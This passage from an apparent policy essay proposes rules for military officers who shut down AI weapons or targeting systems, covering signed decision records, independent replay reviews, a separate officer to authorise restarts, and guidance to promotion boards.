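At present, an officer who switches a system off has to explain the decision, but one who does nothing may leave no record of having decided. This clause would require both to sign a record of their decision and the reasons for it. The captain who kept his battery on might write that an attack was likely, that his crew had caught both errors and that he had put a second operator on the screen. If he could not think of a reason to write down, he might reconsider. The record could hurt him later because it would prove that he had seen the warnings, but the battery's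 logs would prove that anyway, and his entry would at least give his reasons.

Paperwork is a burden during an attack, as Petrov's incomplete log shows. A spoken sentence on a recorded channel should be enough, and the computer should add the time and a copy of the screen.

Even a recorded channel misses some conversations. Managers at Wallops had separated two senior safety officers so that they would have to talk on the recorded network. Null and colleagues still saw staff leave their seats less than fifteen minutes before a launch and talk off the network about a boat in the danger area. The officers wanted to sit where they could see each other's displays, and the NASA team recommended arranging the displays so that they could. A battery should record conversation in the room before resorting to seating two officers apart.

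### Technical review

The review clause would raise the chance that someone can prove a correct shutdown was correct: *On any stop, the unit preserves the software version, its inputs and its logs, and independent engineers replay them.*

Engineers could follow the example of Rocket Lab's replay of its radio signals and run the colonel's tool again on the same night's data, first with the map it had used and then with a current one. If a clinic disappeared from the list the second time, they would know it had been listed because of the original map. That would not prove that the strike would have gone ahead, but it would give the colonel much stronger evidence to show a board than her own suspicion.

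The engineers should judge separately whether the system was faulty and whether the officer had reason to doubt it. Otherwise every needless shutdown would look like the officer's mistake. The engineers should come from outside the programme office and the supplier, since either may have caused the fault. The HALO Act's records and incident repository would help them, provided that a precautionary shutdown counted as an incident.

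The US military already conducts separate investigations after aircraft accidents, one to learn what went wrong and another to collect evidence for legal or administrative action. Witnesses in the safety investigation can speak under a promise of confidentiality, and commanders may not use what they say for discipline. If the same rules covered AI shutdowns, a sergeant who had loaded the wrong map could admit it without her statement being used to discipline her. Investigators might have no other way to learn of the mistake.

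Secrecy could block the review. The logs may contain classified intelligence, and the supplier may refuse to show outsiders how its model works. Contracts can require access for cleared engineers, and the government is in a strong position to demand this before it signs. The harder problem is that a promotion board or the officer's lawyer may be unable to read the findings. The reviewers could issue a short unclassified statement giving the date and saying whether the officer followed the rule and whether her decision was reasonable. She and a cleared lawyer should be able to see the full findings before the reviewers sign the statement, because a secret review could also condemn her unfairly.

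### Who may restart

*The officer who stopped the system may recommend a restart, but a different named officer hears from the technicians, makes the decision and records the reasons.* For the battery, that second officer could be the duty officer at air-defence headquarters, and for the targeting tool, someone in the office that can halt it everywhere.

Every stop rule that allows a restart specifies who must authorise it. Pilots need clearance from whoever leads the flight or runs the exercise, and a platform needs a written decision from one person. The mining rule also requires the decision-maker to be independent of the operator, which would matter if a general were eager to restart a system he favoured. Requiring a separate decision to restart would also have made it harder for launchers to come off standby by accident, as they did in the F-18 case.

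The officer who ordered the stop would benefit too, because if the system was sound, she could turn it back on without admitting that she had been wrong to stop it.

Waiting for a second officer could keep the system off for longer, and in the needless shutdown forty minutes were enough for a missile to arrive. The restart officer should therefore have a deadline. If the technicians still have no answer when it passes, he must either accept the risk of restarting or find other protection for the base. He would need relevant information and a deputy of his own.

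Exceptions should be hard to make on the spot. For many range safety requirements, Space Systems Command (2022) bars anyone below the launch unit's commander from granting a waiver unless its manual specifically allows it. A similar rule for military AI could stop a tired watch officer or an impatient visitor from cancelling a shutdown trigger because it had become inconvenient.

### Instructions to promotion boards

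The clauses so far would do little for the captain if a board still read his forty minutes in standby as a lapse. Service secretaries already give promotion boards written instructions, so they could add one: *Do not count a stop, or a decision to leave a system on, against an officer if the review found it reasonable.*

Congress requires boards to see adverse information, so the reviewers should finish before anyone decides whether the shutdown counts as adverse. If they find the decision reasonable, it should never enter the file as adverse, and the officer could choose whether the board sees the reviewers' statement. Some officers would want the board to see it as evidence of good judgement, while others would prefer not to have the matter mentioned again.

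The instruction should not promise rewards for shutdowns, because an officer who gained credit for each one would have a reason to look for faults that were not there. Boards could instead give credit for preparation that is useful whether or not the system stays on, such as training a crew to fight without it.

Officers may doubt that promotion boards will follow these rules. To reassure them, the services could publish, every few years, the promotion rates of officers with a reasonable shutdown on record and of similar officers without one. With only a few cases, the comparison would prove little, and the services might have to pool their figures to avoid identifying anyone.

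The captain's senior rater could still lower his rating without mentioning the battery's shutdown. A higher commander could check for this by comparing the captain's ratings before and after the shutdown and asking the rater to explain any drop. The rater might have a good reason, such as a real decline in the captain's performance, but he would have to explain it to someone who knew about the shutdown.
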